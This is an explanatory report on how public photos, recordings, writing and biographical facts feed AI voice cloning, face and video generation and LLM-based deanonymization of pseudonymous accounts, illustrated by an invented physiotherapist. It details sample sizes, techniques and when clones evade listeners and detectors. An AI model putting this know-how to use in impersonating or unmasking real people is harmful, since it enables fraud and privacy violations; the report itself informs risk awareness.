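# Public photos, recordings and writing as raw material for AI impersonation

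## What is public self-presentation data, and why did publishing it seem safe?

Public self-presentation data is the photos, video, audio, text and biographical facts that people publish, or let others publish, to present themselves. Examples include a headshot on a clinic's website, a podcast interview, a restaurant review under a real name, and a list of past employers on a networking site. Most working adults have some of this data online. People who need strangers to find them, such as therapists, tradespeople, consultants and performers, publish much more of it because it brings in work.

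For a long time this looked like a small risk. Generative models, which learn from large collections of examples and then produce new text, images, sound or video, have made it larger. They can copy a voice or a face from ordinary published material, and language models can connect scattered posts to a name. The reasons for thinking the risk small held up well enough at the time, but the models have weakened some of them more than others.

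### Four kinds of material

Photos and videos show a person's face and body. Audio recordings, and videos in which the person speaks, capture their voice. Face, body and voice make up most of a person's likeness, the features by which others recognize them.

Writing is a separate kind of data because a text can point to its author through habits of wording and punctuation as well as through its content. According to *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026), the strongest current language models can sometimes name the author of a single new text, and the people most exposed are those with the largest public footprints, such as established authors and very active social media users. The remaining kind is biographical facts, such as qualifications, employers, home town, dates and the names of colleagues. People list some of these on a profile and reveal others in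 passing, in a remark about the school run or a delayed train.

One item often contains several kinds of data. A video of someone demonstrating a stretch shows their face and how they move, records their voice and what they say, and perhaps shows a framed certificate on the wall behind them.

Mara, an invented physiotherapist who works for herself, has a fairly typical collection.

| What Mara has online | Kinds of data in it | Why she published it |
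|---|---|---|
| A headshot on her booking page | Face | New patients like to know who will treat them |
| Ten public clips with 40 minutes of speech in all | Face and body, voice, spoken text, a few facts | Patients can repeat their exercises at home, and strangers can judge her manner before they book |
| A profile on a professional networking site | Biographical facts, a little writing | Doctors can check her training before they refer patients to her |
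| A forum account under a pseudonym | Writing, with facts in passing | She can ask other self-employed clinicians about money, difficult clients and her own back pain without her name on the question |

Each purpose implies an audience, but no technical barrier keeps the material within that audience. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (2026), a study of the risks of synthetic voices, gives the example of lines that professional actors record for a computer game or an audiobook, which can later be used to train a voice-cloning system. The forum account is the only item Mara meant to keep separate from the rest, which is the usual reason for using a pseudonym. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) explains that pseudonyms let people take part in public while separating their posts from their legal identity. The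 same paper warns that a pseudonym hides the legal name but does not stop someone from linking one post to another.

### Attack surface and reference sample

The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a system's *attack surface* as the points on its boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or take data out. By analogy, a person's attack surface is everything an attacker can reach and use, and the part that matters here is published material that someone can turn against the person who published it. The analogy is loose because an administrator can close an unused network port with little loss, whereas Mara's published material is her advertising, and she would lose patients if she took it down.

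A reference sample is a recording, image or text of a person that someone gives a model to imitate. It differs from training data, which a model learns from in bulk before anyone uses it. King (2026), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, describes speech companies crawling YouTube, podcast feeds and audiobooks to gather roughly 10,000 to 100,000 hours of training data. Someone using the model supplies the reference sample later, and a recording may last only a few seconds.

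Mara's clips could serve as training data or as a reference sample. If used for training, they would be a tiny fraction of thousands of hours of recordings, and the finished model would not be about her in any useful sense. But a single clip used as a reference sample determines whose voice the system produces. Researchers call it zero-shot cloning when a system imitates a person from such a sample without being retrained on that person. Few-shot generation is a looser term for producing new material in someone's likeness or style from a handful of examples.

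### Inferring and generating

A model can do two quite different things with what Mara has published.

It can infer facts that she never stated. A graduation year on her profile gives a fair estimate of her age. The view through a window in one of the clips may reveal the street where she practices. Comparing the forum posts with the profile may show that the pseudonymous account is hers. Finding out who is behind an anonymous or pseudonymous record or account is called deanonymization.

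It can also generate a new photo, recording or message that seems to come from her. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses the word deepfake for audio or visual content that misrepresents real people as doing or saying something they did not. A digital replica is any realistic computer-made imitation of an identifiable person's voice or appearance, whether or not it is meant to deceive. A synthetic voice that Mara ordered for her own exercise videos would therefore be a digital replica but not a deepfake. A forged email in her style is neither, though it could do just as much harm to a patient who acts on it.

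Inferring and generating are worth keeping apart because they do harm in different ways. An inference is a claim about Mara. If it is true, it may expose something she wanted to keep private, and if it is false, people may believe it anyway. The harm from a generated recording depends mainly on whether the listener takes the voice for hers, and hardly at all on whether the content is true of her.

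Inference and generation also use the material differently. Inference works better with more material to combine, since each extra post rules out a few more people, while generation can work from one sample of decent quality. A fraud may well use both, with inference supplying the right names and dates and generation supplying a familiar voice to mention them.

### Imitation took skill and many hours of recordings

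Someone who put a talk online in 2010 could reasonably assume that no stranger would fake another one. The leading method of speech synthesis at the time, unit selection, cut recordings of a real speaker into fragments and joined them into new sentences. Automated telephone lines and the first voices of Siri and Alexa used it. King explains that it needed a few tens of hours of speech from a single speaker, which commercial systems got by recording professional voice actors in studios. *Techniques and Challenges in Speech Synthesis* (2017) judged it impractical for even a small team to build such a speech database in a reasonable time.

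Video was harder still. *Synthesizing Obama* (Suwajanakorn, Seitz and Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, 2017) describes a system trained on 17 hours of Barack Obama's weekly addresses, nearly two million frames spanning eight years. The system generated only the area around the mouth, to match a recording of Obama speaking, and took the eyes, head, torso and background from existing footage. The researchers chose Obama partly because so much footage of him was online and in the public domain. Mara's 40 minutes are about a twenty-fifth of those 17 hours, so by the standard of 2017 she was far from a feasible target. But the researchers wrote that their approach could make it possible to model other public figures, or "ourselves", from recordings of Skype calls.

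But imitating a voice did not always require hours of speech. According to King's history of the field, researchers were already adapting synthetic voices to new speakers in 1998, and by 2009 they could do it with very little speech. The term "voice cloning" probably dates back to work published in 2012 that gave synthetic voices to people with motor neurone disease. But these systems never sounded as good as unit selection, so an imitator had to choose between using a short sample and getting a natural result.

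Zero-shot systems let a user imitate a voice with little more than a sample of it. King calls the recent gain in naturalness a step change because listeners may now believe they are hearing a real person, although he adds that the newest systems are less predictable than older ones and make occasional audible mistakes. Building these systems still takes skill and many hours of recordings, but the recordings come from other people, and the company that builds the model collects them once. The need for skill and long recordings therefore no longer protects the voices of private individuals or presidents.

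### Nobody had the time to piece the facts together

It has been clear for decades that a few ordinary facts can identify a person. Latanya Sweeney calculated that zip code, birth date and gender uniquely identify 87% of the US population. Yet pseudonymous accounts mostly stayed pseudonymous. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (large language models), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) attribute this to "practical obscurity", meaning that deanonymization was known to be possible in theory but took too much work to carry out broadly. An attacker needed either data in neat tables that an algorithm could match or a skilled investigator with hours to spare, and such investigators worked on valuable targets rather than, for example, a physiotherapist with a forum account.

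Language models lower the cost of identifying people. Lermen and colleagues argue that the models mostly pick up the same signals a good investigator would notice, and that they do it in minutes for $1 to $4 per profile. In one test, the researchers took the accounts of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had openly linked to their LinkedIn pages, removed the direct identifiers, and had an AI agent with web search try to identify the person behind each account. The agent named 226 of them correctly and 25 wrongly, and almost always declined to guess on the rest.

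That result probably overstates how well the method works. People who link their accounts in public have not tried to hide, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. The odds of identifying Mara, who seldom posts and reveals little, may be much lower, but nobody has measured them. Still, she has lost the protection she had when identifying her wasn't worth an afternoon of anyone's time.

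The change reaches beyond pseudonyms. *How AI fuels identity theft tactics*, an SC Media commentary by an executive of the security company Gen, says that criminals preparing personalized phishing messages can now build a detailed profile of a target in minutes instead of hours. Gen sells identity protection, so its claim calls for some caution, but it is consistent with what the deanonymization experiments found about cost.

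### A headshot held no secret

Ordinary privacy advice told people to guard passwords, bank details and medical records, on the view that harm begins when something hidden gets out. Mara's headshot shows only what any passer-by sees when she unlocks her clinic in the morning. That view was always a little too simple, since birthdays and the names of first schools have long been used as answers to security questions, but it was sensible for faces and voices.

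Inference can make publishing unsafe by deriving private facts from public information. Mara's qualifications are public and harmless, and her posts about back pain are harmless as long as nobody knows who wrote them. Once a model links the two, it reveals health information about a named person, which many legal systems protect more strictly than other personal information.

The old rule does not apply to generation, because the harm requires no secret at any stage. The SC Media commentary gives the example of a voicemail greeting, which might have seemed harmless five years earlier but can now give a scammer the material for a convincing imitation. Health workers have a particular reason to worry. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of the medical literature, describes how attaching a physician's face or voice to a false claim gives it the physician's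 clinical authority, harming both the physician's reputation and the people who believe the claim. A fake clip of Mara recommending a useless supplement would work the same way, and making it would require only what she put online so that patients would trust her.

Secrets still matter. A copy of Mara's voice does not contain her bank password, and whoever makes the copy still has to reach somebody who knows her, or who respects physiotherapists, and give that person a reason to act. But her clips make the copying easier than casual recordings would. Suwajanakorn and colleagues started with Obama partly because there was so much footage of him, but also because it was in high definition, his face filled much of the frame, and he sat in the center, looked into the camera and kept the same manner from week to week. Anyone making a good exercise video for patients aims for nearly all of these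 qualities.

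## How does a model copy a voice from a few seconds of speech?

Ten seconds from one of Mara's exercise clips contain about 25 words. She probably doesn't laugh or ask a question in that time, and some of the sounds of English will be missing. A current cloning system can still use those ten seconds to produce sentences she never said, in a voice that many strangers would take for hers. The sample can be this short because almost everything the system needs to produce speech comes from recordings of other people.

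### Most of the learning happens before the sample arrives

During training, developers give the model a clip of one person's speech and a transcript of another clip of the same person. They then adjust the model to make it more likely to produce the second clip, and repeat this for a very large number of speakers.

During training, the recording the model gets as an example has to differ from the one it must produce. In *MiniMax-Speech* (2025), the AI company MiniMax's account of its speech system, the developers warn that using the same audio for both lets the model pick up the example's words and makes the results worse. Because the recordings differ, the model cannot copy the answer and improves only by learning what stays the same across a person's speech, such as pitch range, resonance, pace and accent. After enough speakers, it has learned how these features vary among people and which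 tend to go together.

The result is a probability distribution:

*p*(speech | text, reference sample)

The *p* stands for probability and the vertical bar means "given". The user supplies what is to the right of the bar: *text*, the words to speak, and *reference sample*, the recording of the person to imitate. To the left is *speech*, which can be any recording the system might produce. The expression gives each possible recording a probability, which is high if the recording sounds like this person saying these words. The system generates speech by picking one recording at random according to these probabilities. Statisticians call this "sampling", which is unrelated to the reference sample. Two requests with the same text and reference sample can therefore give slightly different readings, just as Mara never says a sentence exactly the same way twice.

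Nobody can list every possible recording, so many systems build one piece by piece. A program called a tokenizer converts sound into audio tokens, each of them a number from a fixed list that stands for a short slice of sound. MiniMax's tokenizer produces 25 tokens per second. If *x* is the text, *r* the reference sample and *c*₁, *c*₂, …, *c*ₙ the tokens of the new speech, then

*p*(*c*₁, …, *c*ₙ | *x*, *r*) = *p*(*c*₁ | *x*, *r*) × *p*(*c*₂ | *c*₁, *x*, *r*) × … × *p*(*c*ₙ | *c*₁, …, *c*ₙ₋₁, *x*, *r*)

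Each factor is the probability of the next token given the text, the sample and all the tokens so far. The model draws the tokens one at a time, 250 for ten seconds of speech, and a decoder turns them into sound. Other systems also start from a text and a sample, but they produce a whole stretch of speech at once and refine it in several passes.

It is easier to see why the sample can be short if we split the probability up by voice. Let *v* stand for any voice the system could produce:

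*p*(speech | text, sample) = Σᵥ *p*(speech | text, *v*) × *p*(*v* | sample)

The factor *p*(speech | text, *v*) describes how a given voice would say any text. It is enormously complicated, and the system learns it from the training recordings. The factor *p*(*v* | sample) only describes whose voice is in the sample, and a few seconds of speech are enough to determine most of that. Picking one item from a list of a million takes about 20 yes-or-no answers, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, and even a short recording contains far more information than that. This account is idealized, since no system computes the sum and voices vary continuously instead of forming a list, but it shows how little the system has to learn from the sample.

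Ten seconds of Mara's speech may contain no evidence of how she says "ankle" or how she sounds when frightened. The system then guesses from similar voices in its training recordings, and the guess will be better the more ordinary her voice is.

### A list of numbers, or a recording to continue

Designers have two main ways to feed the sample into a model. One, used by MiniMax, is a speaker encoder, a network that turns a recording of any length into a speaker embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers that represents whose voice it is. The embedding influences the model's choice of every token. Some other systems borrow their encoder from speaker verification, the technology that checks whether a voice belongs to the claimed speaker. MiniMax instead trained its encoder together with the rest of the system so that the embedding would capture what speech synthesis needs.

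The other design has no separate measure of the voice. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (2023) introduced it in a system called VALL-E, which continues the opening of a recording in the same voice, much as a language model continues the opening of a letter in the same style. *VALL-E 2* (2024) describes the steps in VALL-E's successor. The system joins the transcript of the sample to the new text to form one script. It converts the sample into audio tokens and puts them at the start of the output, as though the speaker had already read the first part of the script aloud. Then it generates the tokens for the rest.

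A model that continues a recording, such as VALL-E, copies the room's acoustics and the speaker's emotion along with the voice, so a cheerful clip from an echoing treatment room would tend to give a cheerful fake with an echo. An embedding keeps little besides the voice and manner of speaking, so it needs no transcript and carries over to languages the speaker has never learned. MiniMax's system works in 32 languages, and someone could use an English clip of Mara to fake her speaking Thai.

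The choice of design seems to matter less for how close the copy is. MiniMax's developers trained versions of their system on the same Chinese data and scored each copy with a speaker verification program, which gives more similar voices a higher score. The version that used only an embedding scored 0.730, the one that only continued a transcribed recording scored 0.726, and the one that did both scored 0.746. The developers describe the 0.726 as a significant loss of likeness, but it is only 0.004 below the embedding alone. Doing both helps more, but it can make speech less clear. When the developers made Chinese speakers' copied voices talk in seven other languages, adding the transcribed recording brought the copies closer to the speaker but made the words less clear in all seven. In Czech, a speech recognition program got 5.1% of the words wrong with the recording and 2.8% without it.

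On about 1,000 English test samples, clones from the finished system scored 0.738 for likeness to the reference sample, while a second genuine recording of the same speaker scored 0.730. The clones probably scored higher because they imitate one particular recording, whereas a real person sounds a little different each time. The higher score therefore doesn't mean that a clone represents the speaker's voice better than a genuine recording does.

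### Why papers say "zero-shot", and what retraining adds

Most papers call voice cloning "zero-shot" if the model copies a new voice without being retrained. The name is odd for a method that starts from a recording, because a "shot" is an example that a model receives along with a task. MiniMax's developers use a stricter definition. They call cloning zero-shot if the model receives only a recording, which they treat as an instruction about which voice to use. If the model also receives the recording's transcript, they call it one-shot, because the two together are a worked example of text turned into speech. VALL-E is one-shot by that definition, although the title of its paper uses the term "zero-shot".

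Retraining, or fine-tuning, adjusts a finished model to one person's recordings. MiniMax's version adjusts only the speaker embedding, the list of numbers that represents the voice, and leaves the model unchanged. Starting from the encoder's first estimate, the developers change these numbers until the model reproduces the person's recordings more closely. Each additional speaker requires storing only one more list of numbers, which takes up almost no space. The developers report closer copies and better sound, especially for people with strong accents or distinctive voices. It makes sense that more audio would help these people most, because a guess from similar voices should work worst for them.

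People who want the best possible copy of their own voice still record a lot of speech. In voice banking, someone who expects to lose their speech, for example through motor neurone disease, may record several hours of it so that a device can later speak in their voice. Mara has never done this, but she has published 40 minutes of recorded speech.

### How much audio a copy takes

Providers tend to advertise the shortest sample that will work. Microsoft's *MAI-Voice-2*, a speech model for developers, takes a clip of 10 to 60 seconds. Patti Adank, who studies speech perception at University College London, says in *How Intelligible Are Cloned Voices?*, an episode of the podcast Across Acoustics, that cloning can work from as little as three to ten seconds of speech.

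For her own research, though, Adank used much longer recordings. She and Han Wang gave ElevenLabs, a company that sells voice cloning online, about three minutes of speech from each of ten people. Dolan (2026), in *AI voice clones are easier to understand in noisy environments than real humans*, gives the figure as 348 seconds, or nearly six minutes. Even so, Adank suspects that some northern English speakers' accents came out muddled. She thinks three minutes may be too little for a perfect clone, partly because the speakers read dull test sentences aloud instead of talking freely.

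Other researchers have measured how copies improve with longer samples. *Improving Language Model-Based Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech Synthesis with Multi-Scale Acoustic Prompts* (2023) tested VALL-E with 3 and 6 seconds of speech, and a new system with 1 to 20 sentences as a guide to the person's speaking style. The new system's copies got closer to the real speaker with more sentences. Jin, Liao and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison with *RVCBench*, a set of tests for voice cloning under realistic conditions. They found that likeness rose steeply until the sample reached roughly 8 to 12 seconds and then leveled off, although the strongest models kept improving. These scores come from software, which may miss flaws like the ones Adank describes.

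Studies with human listeners also clone voices from different amounts of speech. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) gave ElevenLabs just two recordings per person. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) gave it about four minutes.

| Year | System | Short sample that works | Audio for a better copy | Source |
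|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2010 | Unit selection, behind the first Siri and Alexa voices | A few tens of hours from one speaker | The same | King |
| 2023 | VALL-E and a system derived from it | 3 seconds | Gains up to 20 sentences in the derived system | *Improving Language Model-Based Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech Synthesis with Multi-Scale Acoustic Prompts* |
| 2025 | ElevenLabs instant cloning | Two recordings | About 4 minutes, the amount one study chose | Barrington and colleagues; Lavan and colleagues |
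| 2025 | MiniMax's system | A short clip, no transcript | Retraining on more speech, mainly for strong accents and unusual voices | *MiniMax-Speech* |
| 2026 | 18 open models | A few seconds | 8 to 12 seconds, with small gains after that | Jin and colleagues |
| 2026 | ElevenLabs, as Adank and Wang used it | 3 to 10 seconds, Adank's figure for cloning in general | More than 3 minutes, if accents matter | Across Acoustics |
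| On offer in 2026 | MAI-Voice-2 | 10 seconds | Up to 60 seconds | Microsoft |

The table leaves out the less natural-sounding adaptive systems that came before zero-shot cloning. Samples have stayed between about 3 and 10 seconds long since 2023, and the section on future models covers whether they can get shorter.

### How convincing the copies are

A clone can succeed by sounding like a particular person or by sounding human, and listeners judge these differently. Barrington and colleagues tested both by cloning the voices of 220 American speakers and recruiting 604 listeners online. In the identity test, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and said whether the same person was speaking in both, without being told that some of the voices might be artificial.

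The typical (median) listener answered "same" every time when both clips were genuine recordings of one person, and 83% of the time when one was a clone. The figure was 11% for genuine recordings of two different people with similar voices, so listeners weren't just answering "same" out of habit. The clones therefore usually passed for the people they imitated.

The other 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and said whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, where guessing would give 50%. About a fifth did no better than chance on the clones. Accuracy was higher for longer clips and for unscripted speech. In a follow-up with 30 new listeners, the median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips, 77% for unscripted ones and 83% for clips in which the speaker read a question aloud and then answered it.

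Lavan and colleagues found that listeners were even worse at telling clones from people. They took 40 speakers from a public database, cloned each voice, and asked 50 British listeners to sort the recordings into human and AI-generated. The listeners called 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices human, a difference small enough to be chance. On a standard measure of how well people tell two things apart, where 0 means not at all, they scored 0.10. In a second experiment, 50 listeners called 70% of the clones and 72% of the real voices human, and scored 0.13. That experiment also included artificial voices that imitated nobody, and listeners called only 39% of those human. This suggests that basing an artificial voice on a recording of a real person makes it more believable, although the two kinds of artificial voice came from different ElevenLabs tools.

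The two studies' results probably differ largely because of the recordings they used. Lavan and colleagues used single sentences read aloud, and they removed breaths, clicks and hesitations from both the real and artificial clips. Barrington and colleagues left more of these imperfections in. Listeners never misjudged six of their recordings, all of which were real and had audible background noise, mouth clicks and the occasional "um". In general, though, background noise did not help listeners tell real clips from artificial ones. The 61% is the better guide for a clip of ordinary talk, while the near-zero scores are the better guide for a short, clean announcement.

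Hearing good clones also seems to make people doubt real voices. Lavan and colleagues played the same 40 real recordings to two groups, along with the generic artificial voices for one group and the clones for the other. The first group called 81% of the real voices human, and the second only 62%.

Adank and Wang played 80 sentences, half spoken by ten real people and half by clones of their voices, to 80 young British adults, with steady background noise at four levels. The listeners typed what they heard and, as Dolan reports, got 67.5% of the words right for the clones and 54.1% for the real speakers. Adank and Wang had expected clones to be hard to understand, since nobody is used to them. According to AIP Publishing's press release *AI Voices Are Easier to Understand than Human Voices* (2026), the clones' advantage also appeared with older listeners, with Americans, and with a filter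 that imitates a cochlear implant.

Adank does not know why the clones are clearer. They have less of the tiny wobble in pitch and loudness that natural voices have, and they were all about equally easy to understand even though the ten people were not. A bad connection therefore won't necessarily make a clone harder to follow than the person it imitates, which removes one possible warning sign. None of the 80 listeners remarked on anything artificial during the test. When the researchers later played the human and cloned versions of a sentence side by side, listeners picked out the human 70.4% of the time, and Adank says she could only guess herself. According to the abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI Voices Outperform Human Speech in Noisy Environments*, a statistical program working from acoustic measurements classified 79.4% of the voices correctly.

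These studies tested strangers, so they are little guide to how well a patient who has seen Mara every week for a year, and remembers her voice much better, would spot a clone of it. But the listeners were paying attention to the voice, and Barrington and colleagues point out that people taking an ordinary phone call may not be. Practice may not help much. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to artificial speech, but the listeners still couldn't tell it from real speech.

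Makers also publish listening results, which deserve less weight. Microsoft says listeners in blind tests often could not reliably tell MAI-Voice-2 from real speech, but it doesn't give the number of listeners or the error rate. *VALL-E 2* claims "human parity" in its full title. MiniMax's system took first place in May 2025 on Artificial Arena, a public leaderboard where people choose between two clips. That ranking is outside evidence, but it shows which clip people preferred, not whether a clone resembles its target.

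### Where cloning breaks down

If a system fills the gaps in a short sample by drawing on similar voices, it should be worst at copying voices that are rare in its training recordings. The Acoustical Society of America's *Can Artificial Intelligence Accurately Clone Dysphonic Voices?* describes a test with people who have voice disorders, which can make a voice hoarse or strained. Listeners were better at spotting clones of these voices than clones of healthy ones. The clones were also easier to understand in noise than the patients were, apparently because the system had smoothed out the effects of the disorder. The muddled accents in Adank's recordings may have a similar cause.

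Jin and colleagues tested for failures more broadly, using 18 open models, 204 speakers and 14,370 test items. They changed one condition at a time, and several of the changes worsened the results.

| Condition | What happened to the clones |
|---|---|
| Background noise in the sample, such as a café or a car | Many models matched the speaker less well, but about half still got the words nearly as right as before |
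| Another person talking in the sample | Every model lost likeness and naturalness as the other voice grew louder |
| Long texts | Every model got more words wrong |
| Typing errors or mixed languages in the text | Most models got more words wrong |
| Scripts from real scam calls | Slightly more wrong words, and less fitting emotion than with ordinary sentences |
| Compression, including a simulated phone line | All models lost sound quality and clarity, and the phone line distorted the sound most |

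The result for scam scripts is a little reassuring, because frauds often depend on a voice that sounds frightened or hurried. But a language model, Google's Gemini, did the scoring, and a small check with human raters agreed with it only in broad direction. The phone line result is harder to interpret, because a phone line also distorts real voices. This gives the listener less to compare, and the distortion may hide a clone's flaws as easily as it exposes them.

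Models also did worse outside English. FishSpeech got 3% of the words wrong in one English test and 47% in Chinese. Larger models were not always more reliable. CosyVoice, with 639 million parameters, beat Higgs, with nearly six billion, whenever the language changed. Results also varied with the speaker's accent, but several accent groups had only one speaker, so the tests cannot show which accents are hardest to copy.

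Jin and colleagues also ran nine detection programs on 300 real and 300 cloned recordings from ten speakers. They report an equal error rate, the point at which a program wrongly accuses real speech as often as it lets clones through, so that 50% would be no better than guessing. For the model OZSpeech the median across the nine programs was under 1%. For Qwen3-TTS, which had the highest likeness score in the main English tests, it was 41%. Jin and colleagues caution that the programs may partly have picked up differences in recording conditions, which would make clones look easier to detect than they are. (The benchmark also covers noise that people add to their recordings on purpose to spoil a clone, which belongs with the section on data minimization.)

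These figures are averages over everything a model produced, but an impersonator can discard the bad clips. Lavan and colleagues regenerated clips with obvious flaws before any listener heard them, reasoning that people who wanted to deceive would do the same. Mara's recordings would also help an impersonator, because she films alone in a quiet room and speaks clearly, which avoids the noise and competing voices that caused the models trouble. Faking her side of a live conversation is probably harder, because there is little time to replace a bad sentence. Barrington and colleagues suggest that a suspicious listener should keep the caller talking and ask open-ended questions, since listeners in their study judged longer and unscripted speech more accurately.

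## How much does a model need to copy a face or a way of writing?

One photo is now enough to make new pictures of a person, or a short video in which they seem to speak. Copying a writing style takes more material. Given a few pages of an ordinary person's writing, most language models still produce text that software can tell apart from that person's own, although human readers are less likely to notice the difference. For faces and writing, as for voices, the sample only has to supply what is particular to one person, because the system has learned the rest from other people's material.

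### From retraining to a single photo

Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022), in *DreamBooth*, put a particular subject into new pictures by retraining an image model on three to five photos of it. They used a diffusion model, which learns to make pictures by removing noise from them. They labeled each photo of, for example, one particular dog "a V dog", where V stands for a rare string of letters that meant little to the model beforehand. Then they trained the model to make this error small:

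error = ‖*x̂*(noisy *x*, "a V dog") − *x*‖² + λ ‖*x̂*(noisy *x′*, "a dog") − *x′*‖²

Here *x* is one of the photos, *x̂* is the model's attempt to restore a picture from a noisy copy, and *x′* is a picture of some other dog that the model had generated before the retraining. The first term ties V to this dog. The second term stops "dog" from coming to mean only this dog, and λ sets the second term's weight. After about five minutes of training on one processor, a user could ask for "a V dog" in front of any background. Ruiz and colleagues tested the method on 21 objects and nine live subjects such as dogs and cats, so their results are weak evidence about human faces, where viewers notice much smaller errors.

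Developers still train models on individual people. In *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models*, Ren, Zhang and Xia (2026) did this with several open image models in a comparison covering about 300 people. The training generally made the pictures resemble the person more but often made them look worse.

Many newer systems need no training on the person. Some pass a photo through an identity encoder, which does for faces what a speaker encoder does for voices. General image models such as OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 accept a photo directly, along with a written instruction. For video, the usual input is a single portrait and an audio clip, as in the *LongCat-Video-Avatar 1.5 Technical Report* (2026). The model has learned from footage of other people how the lips, cheeks and head move during speech, and it applies those movements to the portrait. The audio can also be cloned,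 as in *Vorch-Human* (2026), whose system generates both the picture and the speech from a face image and a voice sample for each person.

### Separating the face from everything else

To show the same person in a new pose or light, a model has to separate the person's features from the pose, lighting and other details of the photo. *MYSTIQUE* (Cheng, Hyde and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that puts one person's face into a picture of somebody else and keeps that picture's expression, lighting and hair, which film studios want for stunt doubles. According to the paper, this separation is difficult because the ideal training examples, pairs of photos in which two people have the same expression in the same scene, hardly exist.

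Developers therefore train much as speech developers do. They give the model several photos of one person, and it has to rebuild the face in one of them using the others. The model also needs the expression and lighting of the photo it is rebuilding, but it can copy the face from those inputs too. If it learns to do this, the wrong person's jaw later shows in its output. Cheng and colleagues made copying less useful by hiding 95 to 99% of the photo in training, distorting the face in the copy that supplies the expression, and sometimes replacing that face with an invented person's.

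MYSTIQUE's developers compared it with eight other systems by measuring how far the jawline in each result followed the wrong person, from 0 for not at all to 1 for an exact copy. Six of the eight scored between 0.78 and 0.95, and MYSTIQUE scored 0.34.

### How close the copies come

Most tests of likeness use a face recognition program, which turns each face into a list of numbers and scores two faces by the cosine of the angle between their lists. A score of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and two strangers usually score near 0. Different real photos of the same person score below 1 because age, light and expression change the numbers. In Cheng and colleagues' test, a real photo scored 0.677 on average against other photos of the same person.

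| System | Sample of the person | Likeness score | Human judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2, tested by Ren and colleagues | One photo | 0.64 | People who knew the subject preferred pictures that also used a trained profile |
| NB2, tested by Ren and colleagues | One photo | 0.50 | The same |
| MYSTIQUE, tested by Cheng and colleagues | One photo | About 0.47 | None reported for one photo |
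| MYSTIQUE, tested by Cheng and colleagues | 24 photos | 0.601 | Preferred for likeness in 90% of trials against eight other systems |
| InSwapper, tested by Cheng and colleagues | 24 photos | 0.715 | MYSTIQUE preferred in 98% of trials |
| The video system in *Vorch-Human* | A face image and a voice sample | 0.683, or 0.581 with several people in the video | None reported for likeness |

Scores from different studies are not comparable, because the reference photos and tasks differ. They can mislead even within one study. InSwapper, a face-swapping program from 2022, got a higher recognition score than a genuine photo, yet raters who saw three photos of the target almost always found MYSTIQUE's result more like that person. Cheng and colleagues explain that recognition programs learn to decide whether two photos show the same person, and respond little to the shape of the face. The scores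 also favor systems trained against the same recognition program. The human judgments are imperfect too, since the 42 raters agreed with each other only moderately.

Likeness also drops when the face is small or the picture is edited repeatedly. Ren and colleagues measured a likeness score for GPT-Image-2 of about 0.71 when the face was large in the picture and 0.56 when it took up less than a tenth of the picture's height. After four successive edits to the same picture, the score fell from 0.71 to 0.53, because each edit started from the errors of the last. The researchers work for Phota Labs, whose product stores a reusable profile of a person's appearance. Adding that profile raised GPT-Image-2's score for new pictures from 0.64 to 0.78. The ten people in their preference study, or others who knew them, also preferred the pictures made with the profile, but they were judging image quality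 and how well the picture followed the instruction as well as likeness.

Whether a picture passes for a photo is a separate question, and people are bad at judging it. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviews nine studies of fake faces, and many of them found that untrained people did little better than guessing when the fakes were good. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (Kramer, Jones and colleagues, 2025) extended the finding to faces that viewers already know.

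Talking video is improving, but more can go wrong with it. In the *LongCat-Video-Avatar 1.6 Technical Report* (2026), 270 people rated how human the generated videos looked, using 508 pairs of images and audio clips. The average rating for realistic portraits rose from 3.08 for the previous version to 3.44, while ratings for cartoon-like inputs fell slightly. These ratings compare versions and don't measure how often viewers would mistake a video for a real recording.

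In *THEval. Evaluation Framework for Talking Head Video Generation*, Quignon, Chopin and colleagues (2025) generated 85,000 videos with 17 systems and found that existing automatic scores agreed poorly with viewers' judgments. One reason, according to *Live Avatar* (2025), is that a system can score well on lip synchronization by exaggerating mouth movements.

### What one photo leaves out

Mara's headshot shows her from the front, with one expression, in one light. It does not show her profile, her teeth if her mouth is closed, how she uses her hands or how she walks. A model fills in these missing details with ones typical of similar-looking people, just as a voice-cloning system fills in sounds missing from a sample. The result can look natural and still be wrong in ways that only people who know Mara would notice.

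*Live Avatar* reports that EchoMimic V2, one of the systems it compares, relies on fixed templates for the hands, so it tends to ignore the posture in the photo and give everyone the same default one. Better systems produce more varied movement, but it is still not the movement of the person in the photo. Tests seldom check whether a video matches how that person moves. Ren and colleagues measured only faces, although they note that people also recognize one another by build and posture. In *Kandinsky S2V 1.0* (2026), judges compared videos for natural motion and for the quality of hands and teeth, which doesn't show whether the person actually moves that way.

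An impersonator has two ways around the gaps. One is to use more pictures. Going from one photo to 24 closed almost two thirds of the gap between MYSTIQUE's score and that of a real photo, and Mara's exercise clips contain thousands of frames that show her face and body in motion. The other is to borrow a body. In a face swap, somebody else supplies the posture and gestures, and the system replaces only the face and perhaps the ears and neck. (The same technique puts people's faces into sexual images, which the section on recorded harm covers.)

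### Imitating ordinary writers from a few pages

There are two common ways to make a language model write like a particular person. The simpler is to put samples of the person's writing in the prompt and ask for something new in the same style, which leaves the model unchanged. The other is to fine-tune the model on the person's texts, which makes it more likely to use that person's wording.

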